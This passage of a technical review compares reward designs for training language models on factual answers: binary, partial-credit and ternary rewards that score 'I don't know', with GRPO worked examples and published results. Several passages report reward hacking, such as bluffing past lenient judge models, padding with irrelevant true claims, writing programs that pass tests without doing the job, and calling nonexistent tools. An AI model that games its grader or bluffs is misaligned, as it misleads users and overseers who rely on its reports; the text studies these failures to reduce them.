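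The reward in this experiment stayed binary, but "I don't know" became the correct answer to 10% of the questions. A refusal still earned nothing on the other 90%, so the reward gave the policy a reason to look for missing information but no reason to admit that it couldn't solve an answerable problem.

The measurements have two limitations. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that switched to "cannot be determined" would have been counted as no longer refusing. Their answerable test questions were also all mathematical, so the jump in refusal rate to 94% and 99% on unanswerable factual questions could mean that the models recognised these questions as unanswerable, as Shi and colleagues conclude, or that they had begun to refuse factual questions in general. Tests on answerable factual questions would have shown which explanation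 was right.

### Rare success and noisy updates

Li and Ng offer a different explanation of why reinforcement learning might increase hallucination. They compared six pairs of models on three tests. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a judge model decided whether each answer was truthful. For HaluEval, the tested model had to pick the correct answer from two options. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses for models from two of the companies.

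| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three, so training for reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Four of the six pairs provide little evidence about reward, because their reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written solutions and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

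The HaluEval scores are also odd, because one of the imitating models got 11.6% where random guessing would get 50%. A model that only lacked the facts would do better, so many of the errors probably have another cause, such as failing to give a usable verdict.

Li and Ng's theory starts from the size of each update. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a rollout changes the weights by its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Under binary reward, wrong rollouts don't change the weights. If the policy is right with probability *p*, the variance of the update is proportional to *p*(1-*p*).

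The variance, *p*(1-*p*), is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* does, although they conclude that it is extremely high when *p* is small. The noise relative to the average update, √((1-*p*)/*p*), does grow as *p* falls, from 1 at *p* = 0.5 to about 10 at *p* = 0.01. When success is rare, most updates are zero and a few are large, so learning is slow and erratic.

That explains why a policy struggles to learn facts it rarely produces. It doesn't by itself explain why the policy would state falsehoods, since noise is no more likely to push it toward wrong answers than toward abstentions. Li and Ng add that a policy has to keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded one, and most of those are wrong. They also note that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so binary reward can leave an existing error in place. This is the zero-advantage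 case in GRPO. The guessing argument is still needed to explain why abstentions disappear.

Their remedy checks the reasoning as well as the answer. They split each rollout into sentences, and a second model compares each sentence with a Wikipedia passage. A sentence scores +1 if the passage supports it, -1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The rollout's reward is its answer score plus the average of its sentence scores.

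Li and Ng then adjust the advantage sentence by sentence. A supported sentence in a rollout with a negative advantage gets a positive advantage of the same size, and a contradicted sentence in a rollout with a positive advantage gets a negative one. If a rollout correctly stated that the IEEE gives the Rosenblatt Award and then named the wrong winner, training could reinforce the first statement and discourage the second. Rollouts with equally wrong answers can also differ in their sentence scores, so a group without a correct answer can still provide a training signal.

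They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO on the same data scored lower on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, so the data alone can't explain the improvement. However, the method needs a passage of evidence for each factual question, and it could reward padding with true but irrelevant sentences. Li and Ng found no sign of padding in response length, which was similar under ordinary GRPO.

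### When the grader is wrong

If a policy can't produce the right answer, it earns a reward only when the verifier accepts a wrong one. A small flaw in the verifier is therefore far more serious for hard questions than for easy ones.

Suppose a judge model wrongly accepts 3% of wrong answers, and the policy always attempts the question.

| Policy's chance of a correct answer | Share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong |
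|---|---|
| 40% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% |

In a group of eight wrong answers, the judge accepts at least one 22% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single correct answer. Over many questions, this reinforces whatever the accepted answers have in common. A judge is unlikely to mistake "I don't know" for the right answer, so its errors reward bluffing more often than abstaining.

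The accepted answers may have confidence and detail in common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward favouring length and confidence pushes the policy towards detailed fabrication, and that using a language model as the judge makes this worse. Kalai and colleagues likewise warn that model graders, which are used in four of the ten benchmarks they reviewed, may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

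Programming tasks have a similar weakness. The verifier usually runs a set of tests, which cover only part of what the program should do. If the policy can't solve the task, it may be able to earn a reward only by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job.

Impossible tasks are useful for finding such faults, because any reward on them must be a grading error. They also show what a model does when no honest answer would count as success. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who gave models requests that needed a tool when the models had none, or only an irrelevant one. After reinforcement learning for reasoning, the models were more likely to call tools they didn't have, even when the training consisted of mathematics problems and involved no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little, and further training against the behaviour made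 the models less useful. These results concern invented tools, not deceived graders, but they suggest that the habit of always producing something can spread well beyond the tasks where it was rewarded.

### Benchmarks that deduct for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention might still score lower than a flawed answer under its instructions. In 2026, Ravikumar found no reward for abstention in four other widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

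Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error -*L*, then answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* - (1-*p*)*L*. This is better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1+*L*). A deduction of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a deduction of 3 above 75% and a deduction of 9 above 90%.

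Deducting points for wrong answers can change a ranking considerably. Ravikumar rescored the 2024 SimpleQA results with a deduction of 1 for each wrong answer. GPT-4o dropped from second place to sixth of eight models, with -22.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up from third to second, with -7.2. All eight scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come first. A ranking that uses deductions therefore needs to include how often each model answers.

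AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, already deducts 1 for each error. In 2025, according to Ravikumar, only three of 36 models scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, seems to have done better. The website Live in the Future reports that it answered 57% correctly, the highest accuracy on the test at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the second must be a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. On that reading, it got about 37% of all questions wrong and abstained on 6%. Its score would be about +20 with a deduction of 1 for each error, but about -54 with a deduction of 3.

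A model might abstain more if it is told that errors carry a larger penalty. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated the scoring rule in each question, expressing the penalty as an equivalent partial credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with deductions equivalent to 3 and 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero. This means they were right on fewer than 75% and 90%, respectively, of the questions they chose to answer. SimpleQA is a harsh test because its writers selected questions that models had got wrong.

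Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard: having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every deduction for wrong answers. With no deduction, abstaining made no sense, so the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two.

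## Partial credit

If a question asks for a country and a year, a binary reward gives the same score to an answer with only the country right as to one with both wrong. Partial credit rewards the share of the answer that is right. Researchers apply it to four things.

| What earns credit | A partly right attempt | A way to score higher without being more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an answer | Right country, wrong year | Guess every remaining part |
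| True claims in a long text | A biography with 24 true claims out of 30 | Add safe, general claims |
| Items in a rubric (a checklist for judging answers) | Medical advice that urges emergency care but omits the warning signs | Write more, to cover more items |
| Facts or steps in the reasoning | True facts followed by the wrong conclusion | State true facts that don't bear on the question |

All four can give GRPO a signal when no rollout in a group is fully correct. If eight biographies each contain at least one error, a reward for the share of true claims still pushes the policy away from a biography with 12 true claims out of 30 and towards one with 27. Rubric items can likewise give different scores to incomplete answers, and credit for steps can do the same for wrong solutions.

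### An answer with two parts

Suppose the country and the year are worth 0.5 each, and the policy names the right country with probability 0.9 and the right year with probability 0.05, independently. All-or-nothing scoring gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Partial credit gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The table compares three possible replies, and its last column includes a small deduction for errors.

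| Reply | All or nothing | 0.5 per right part | 0.5 per right part, -0.1 per wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and a guessed year | 0.045 | 0.475 | 0.370 |
| Country only | 0 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the country and leaving the year blank earns an average of 0.45, and guessing the year raises that average by 0.025. Partial credit therefore doesn't remove the incentive to guess, which now applies to each part separately. Deducting more than about 0.026 for a wrong year would make leaving it blank the better choice.

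The scale matters most when the policy can't get full credit. If the policy can correctly give both the country and the year, doing so earns the most reward under all three scales, and the choice of scale mainly affects how fast it learns. If it lacks knowledge of the year, the scale determines whether its best available reply is a guess, a partial answer or an abstention.

Partial credit also makes more groups useful for training. If the policy always fills in both parts, only 31% of groups of eight contain a fully correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring provides no training signal in the other 69%. With partial credit, rewards differ within about 70% of groups, but much of that signal concerns the country, which the policy can already name.

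Partial credit can also reinforce errors. Suppose seven rollouts give the right country but the wrong year, and the eighth gets both wrong. GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth -2.65. The update therefore makes the seven wrong years more likely along with the right country.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is an old technique that adds rewards for progress to speed up learning, but it can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and earned a reward whenever it moved closer. Moving away was not penalized, so the program learned to ride in small circles near the start.

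Their theorem identifies the extra rewards that are safe. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to success. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far. Each time the model moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) - Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount applied to later rewards. Any policy that was best before the change is still best after it, and the reverse also holds. For any other form of extra reward, there is some task in which it changes which policy is best.

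The proof is simplest when *γ* = 1. The extra rewards over a whole rollout are Φ(*s*₁) - Φ(*s*₀), then Φ(*s*₂) - Φ(*s*₁), and so on. When they are added up, everything cancels except Φ(end) - Φ(*s*₀). The theorem sets the potential of a finished rollout to zero, so the total is -Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the question and is therefore the same for every policy.

Suppose the potential rises to 0.5 once the text contains the right country. Naming the country then adds 0.5 to the reward, but finishing the answer subtracts 0.5, so an answer with the right country and the wrong year gets no net credit for the country. Partial credit on a final answer is not subtracted later, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it, and it can change which answer is best. The developer may want this, since a country without a year can be useful. But it is a new goal, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that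 pursuing it leads to fully correct answers.

Shaping that does satisfy the theorem would also be useless in the GRPO experiments described so far if it were added only to each rollout's total reward. Every rollout for a question would receive the same constant, which doesn't affect the advantages. Such shaping can help only when the training method assigns credit to separate steps.

Without the guarantee, a designer can still make sure that partial success never earns more than complete success. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents whose software tools sometimes fail. A completed task earned between 0.3 and 1, depending on how many steps it took. An uncompleted task earned 0.3 times the share of the required actions the agent had performed. Leaving aside a separate penalty for repeated calls, an uncompleted task could therefore never earn more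 than a completed one. Without the partial credit, every attempt would have received the same reward on 38% of the training tasks.

A low cap on partial credit doesn't weaken the signal when every attempt fails, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small differences in reward. If seven attempts earn 0.1 and one earns 0.2, the best one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the group's only success. This scaling also amplifies grader errors. If all eight attempts are equally good and a judge model mistakenly gives one an extra 0.1, that attempt also gets +2.65.

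### Rubrics for heart medicine

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with rubrics. In their example, a reply to a question about chest pain earns two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, two for mentioning emergency services and one for listing warning signs. A judge model checks each item separately.

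In one study, researchers rescored 6,000 completions from training, in 1,000 groups of six, with eight reward functions. A binary reward, which required a perfect rubric score, was above zero for 21 completions, or 0.35%. A linear reward, proportional to the score, was above zero for 62.2%. Under the binary reward, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have provided no training signal, and some completions that met about 90% of their rubric would have received zero reward.

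These figures describe only how the rewards are distributed and don't measure what a model learns from them. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report training a model with the binary reward. They trained models with several kinds of partial credit and tested them on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward in training | Score on HealthBench questions |
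|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 36.2% |
| Weighted share of rubric items, with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| One overall grade from the judge | 41.2% |
| Hybrid: share of points, less violations, plus a bonus for a perfect score | 49.8% |
| Complexity: similar, but with a bonus for longer rubrics instead | 50.2% |

The weighted share, a simple form of partial credit, gave no statistically significant gain over the starting model (*p* = 0.10). Neither did another reward, which was above zero for all 6,000 completions (*p* = 0.38). A reward that is rarely zero is therefore not enough to ensure a significant gain, and the 62.2% is weak evidence about how well a linear reward would train a model.

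It is unclear why the last two rewards worked so much better. Ahmadi and colleagues point to the complexity bonus, which multiplies the reward by a factor that grows with the number of rubric items. Under GRPO as they describe it, the bonus can't be the reason, because all six completions in a group answer the same question and share one rubric. The bonus multiplies their rewards by the same factor and leaves their advantages unchanged. The Hybrid reward also has no such bonus and did about as well.

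Answer length may partly explain the result. The two successful models took about ten seconds per answer, compared with five seconds before reinforcement learning and six for the models trained with the other rewards. A longer answer can cover more rubric items without being more accurate.

A clinician on the team read 56 answers from the Complexity model and found 34 acceptable. She rated eight as risking serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information, and she flagged only one incorrect fact. She didn't rate answers from the starting model, so the review can't show whether training made these faults more or less common.

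### True claims in long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. Their reward uses VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against web search results. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, the reward is

*F*/(*T*+1) + *λ* log(1+*F*) + *μ* × *W*.

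The three terms measure precision, detail and relevance. *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* are the weights on detail and relevance.

The precision term determines when a doubtful claim is worth including. Adding a claim that is true with probability *p* changes the term's expected value from *F*/(*T*+1) to (*F*+*p*)/(*T*+2), which is an increase only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*T*+1). With nine true claims out of ten, a new claim must be more than 82% likely to be true. With four out of ten, the threshold is 36%, so a policy that makes many errors has less reason to leave out its guesses. The detail term lowers the threshold, for example from 82% to 73% with nine true claims out of ten and *λ* = 0.1.

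The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate measures general helpfulness and is based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
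| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best factual scores and the least helpful answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

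The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under this reward for precision alone, even though a very short answer with a single safe claim could have perfect precision. The 1 in the denominator probably helped. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means an answer with one true claim scores only 0.5, while one with 50 scores 0.98.

The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two. This is good evidence that the lost helpfulness came from a gap in the reward and not from partial credit itself. A small Llama model judged relevance in training and GPT-4o judged the win rate, so the improvement doesn't just reflect one model's preferences. The factual scores are less independent, because training and testing both used versions of VeriScore and no human checked the claims. Reinforcement learning also accounts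 for only about half of the gain in precision, because supervised fine-tuning had already raised it from 45.0% to 55.9%.

### Facts within the reasoning

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for facts in the reasoning, to avoid reinforcing invented reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single statements and checks each one against reference texts. *KnowRL* then adds the fraction of supported statements to the other rewards, which are 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and -1 for a wrong answer, plus 1 for following the required format or minus 1 for breaking it.

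They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with different parts of this reward, and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions.

| Reward | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but -1 for a refusal | 78.7% | 20.3% |

The model answered only 1% to 2% of the questions correctly in every row, so these rewards changed how often it refused, not how often it was right. Most of the reduction in errors came from the reward for the answer, which includes the point for refusing. Adding credit for facts to the format and answer rewards reduced errors by three percentage points, or nine questions, which could be due to chance. On a Chinese version of the test, the same addition increased errors from 41.0% to 58.3%.

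Rewarding only factuality increased errors on SimpleQA. This reward does not penalize wrong answers, and true statements in the reasoning earn the same credit whatever answer follows. The other terms in the full reward reduce this problem. A wrong answer with perfectly factual reasoning earns 1 in total, less than the 2 earned by a refusal with no supported facts.

One true statement is enough for full fact credit, so a policy can also improve its share by reasoning less. The reasoning did become much shorter during training, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to stop when it lacked the knowledge. But the reward would favour shorter reasoning whether or not the model had learned this.

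KnowRL gives one reward for the whole rollout, so true statements raise the reward for the false ones around them. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns credit to the words that state each fact.

1. GPT-4o extracts the facts from the reasoning and marks the tokens that express each one.
2. A verifier compares each fact with reference texts and gives it a score *r* between -1 (no support) and +1 (full support).
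3. The verifier scores the fact again without the most relevant sentence of evidence. A large change suggests that the original score rested on real evidence, so the fact gets a weight *w* close to 1. A small change gives a lower weight.
4. The tokens that state the fact get the advantage (1-*w*)*A* + *wr*|*A*|, where *A* is the rollout's ordinary advantage. All other tokens keep *A*.

In the Rosenblatt example, a rollout that names the right organisation but the wrong winner has an ordinary advantage of -0.38. If the true statement scores *r* = 0.9 and removing the key sentence changes the score by 0.8, the weight is 0.96 and the statement's tokens get an advantage of +0.31. If removing the sentence doesn't change the score, the weight is 0.31 and the tokens get -0.16, which is closer to the ordinary advantage.

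This weighting can reinforce invented facts. If nothing in the evidence supports a claim, removing a sentence of evidence may not change how firmly the verifier rejects it, so the claim gets the low weight of 0.31. With *r* = -0.9 and a rollout advantage of +1, the claim's tokens would still get +0.41.

Xie and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on the same data, and compared average scores on four tests of factual accuracy. GRPO with rewards only for format and answer scored 23.2. Credit for facts lowered the score to 22.7 with KnowRL and to 20.0 with Li and Ng's stepwise reward. FARCA scored 25.4.

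Placing the credit precisely seems to account for some of the difference. When Xie and colleagues spread the credit over whole sentences, the average fell by about one point, to 24.4, and it fell by a similar amount when they trusted every verdict equally. FARCA also scored ten points higher than plain GRPO on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and kept most of that lead whichever component they removed. Something other than the individual components may therefore have differed between the runs.

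### Rewarding only responses without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that all-or-nothing scoring works better than partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if retrieved web documents contradict anything in the response, and 1 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against up to eight passages.

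Unlike ordinary binary reward, Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 to "I don't know", because that answer contradicts nothing. It also gives 1 to an invented claim that the documents don't mention.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR as the reward and, for comparison, with the share of supported claims, as measured by VeriScore. The AlpacaEval test uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests.

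| Reward in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

After training, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped false claims. On PopQA, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the facts.

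The argument that Binary RAR is harder to game depends on how small changes to a response affect its reward. If a reward is based on the share of true claims, a response with five errors scores higher with every true sentence added, however trivial. Binary RAR gives that response no reward until all five errors are removed, and adding a sentence can only risk another error. The model trained with VeriScore, which gives partial credit, did drift towards vague, general statements.

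A closer comparison changed only the reward scale. When the verifier, Qwen3-32B, rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. But a binary reward isn't enough on its own. Chen, Asai and colleagues also converted VeriScore to pass or fail at a 50% threshold, and answer quality still fell.

The later conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical argument. With a KL penalty of strength *β*, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/*β*). Binary RAR multiplies all error-free responses by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. Suppose a policy originally gives a detailed correct answer 3% of the time, "I don't know" 1% of the time and errors the rest. If training removed every error, the policy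 would give the detailed answer 75% of the time and "I don't know" 25%. A reward with many values would also shift probability among the error-free responses, towards whichever style scores highest. Real training stops well short of this ideal, since 37.5% of claims were still wrong.

The experiments don't fully support the claim, in the conference version's summary for general readers, that models can't cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001 in one experiment, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative responses. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. All-or-nothing scoring favors short responses more than scoring by the share of true claims does. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 95% at any length, but a response with five claims is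 free of errors 77% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time.

The comparison with continuous rewards may also favor Binary RAR. The VeriScore reward, as the Binary RAR paper describes it, had no relevance term, which is what restored helpfulness in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The researchers also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, but the model trained with VeriScore ended 23% down on AlpacaEval, so it doesn't seem to have been held to the same limit.

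If the documents expose every error in the two-part question, Binary RAR gives an expected reward of 0.045 for the country and a guessed year, 0.9 for the country alone, and 1 for "I don't know". This removes the incentive to guess the year, but it also favours withholding a country that the policy knows with 90% confidence. Partial credit would favour giving the country, whereas Binary RAR leaves it to the KL penalty to discourage withholding it.

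All-or-nothing scoring could work for Binary RAR but would give almost no signal with the heart-medicine rubrics. A perfect rubric score requires the answer to contain everything on a list, which the policy almost never achieved. Binary RAR only requires that the answer contain no errors, which a policy can achieve by saying less. It therefore suits tasks where omissions do little harm. If a task needs a complete answer, the reward should give credit for each part. Binary RAR also needs a policy that already abstains or hedges sometimes, as Qwen3-8B did, because otherwise every rollout in a group may contain an error and earn 0.

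## Rewarding "I don't know"

A ternary reward scores abstentions separately, usually below correct answers and above wrong ones. The score for abstaining determines the probability of being correct above which answering earns more, on average, than abstaining.

### The threshold in a reward

Let a correct answer earn *c*, an abstention *a* and a wrong answer *w*. If the policy is right with probability *p*, an attempt earns *pc* + (1-*p*)*w* on average. This is more than *a* when

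*p* > (*a* - *w*)/(*c* - *w*).

| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | -0.5 | -1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | -1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | -9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The first row is binary reward, under which a model should guess if it has any chance of being right. The last row matches Binary RAR, which gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer.

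To set a confidence threshold *t*, a designer can give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract *t*/(1-*t*) for an error. This is the earlier rule for benchmark deductions, solved for the deduction. Kalai and colleagues (2025) list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. Rewards of 1, *t* and 0 for correct answers, abstentions and errors set the same threshold. The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow for it.

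The threshold applies to the policy's true chance of being right. The policy never observes this chance, so it has to learn from its rollouts which questions it tends to get wrong.

### Eight rollouts with three rewards

The earlier group of eight rollouts for the Rosenblatt question had one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong names. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong answer, the mean reward is (1 - 5)/8 = -0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The table compares the resulting advantages with those under binary reward and under a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer.

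| Reward (correct, abstention, wrong) | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +2.65 | -0.38 | -0.38 |
| 1, 0, -1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | -0.71 |
| 1, 0, -9 | +1.44 | +1.21 | -0.77 |

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and -1 for a wrong answer, the update makes both "Michio Sugeno" and "I don't know" more likely, and the wrong names less likely. The six attempts to name someone have an average advantage of -0.24, compared with +0.13 under binary reward, so the update no longer favors guessing on this question.

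Whether abstaining is rewarded or penalized depends on the other rollouts in the group. *TIAR* (2026) shows that abstaining is better under these rewards when fewer than half of the attempts are correct. In a group with four correct rollouts, two abstentions and two errors, each abstention would get -0.30. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues say that any group with both abstentions and a correct rollout discourages abstention, but the Rosenblatt group has a correct rollout and still reinforces "I don't know".

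Ternary reward also provides a training signal when no rollout is correct, as long as at least one abstains. In a group with two abstentions and six errors, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error gets -0.58, whereas binary reward would give all eight an advantage of zero. If every rollout is an error, they all receive a reward of -1 and there is no training signal.

GRPO weakens the effect of the penalty's size. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as abstentions and errors, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with all three outcomes (correct answers, abstentions and errors) were rare and became rarer during training. GRPO may therefore not reach the behaviour that, according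 to the formula, earns the most reward.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG with GRPO, once with a binary reward and once with a reward of +1, 0 or -1. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue; the last two have questions that require combining several facts. They ran the experiment both closed-book and with retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four test sets, in percent.

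| Model and setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, closed-book | Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, closed-book | Before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama, with documents | Before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
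| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | Before training | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

Without documents, ternary reward mostly turned errors into abstentions. Llama's errors fell by 33 points and its abstentions rose by 34, while its correct answers fell by one. Qwen's correct answers fell by four points. With documents, Llama's correct answers rose by almost seven points, but Qwen's fell by one. Binary reward produced more correct answers than ternary reward in all four settings.

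Llama mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly. In the closed-book setting, its rate of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower with ternary than with binary reward, and its rate of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. Judging by these net changes, only about 12% of the answers it withheld would have been right, far below the 50% above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

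Wei and colleagues also examined a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with documents. The Llama model trained with ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of them and got 15.5% wrong, while the one trained with binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that the ternary-reward model abstains when it should, but it doesn't show whether the model also abstains needlessly, because the subset contains almost no questions that the models could answer.

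Llama's learned tendency to abstain carried over only partly to other questions. On closed-book CRAG, 70% of the answers it gave were right. On MuSiQue, only 34% were, so it still answered many questions on which abstaining would have earned a higher reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. R-Tuning, a supervised alternative, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in all 256 samples. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K.

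Labeling in advance the questions the model can't answer didn't improve the ternary reward. In one variant, Wei and colleagues used the same 256 samples to identify these questions and gave +1 for abstaining on them. With documents, Llama's average share of correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and its error rate stayed at 19%. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed.

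They also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best because it gives the highest score, measured as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But an abstention also counts as 0 in this score. If an abstention is worth 0.5 to the user, the policy trained with a reward of +0.5 scores highest, with 51.6 points against 49.2 for the policy trained with 0. If an abstention is worth -0.5, the policy trained with 0 scores highest, slightly ahead of the one trained with -0.5.

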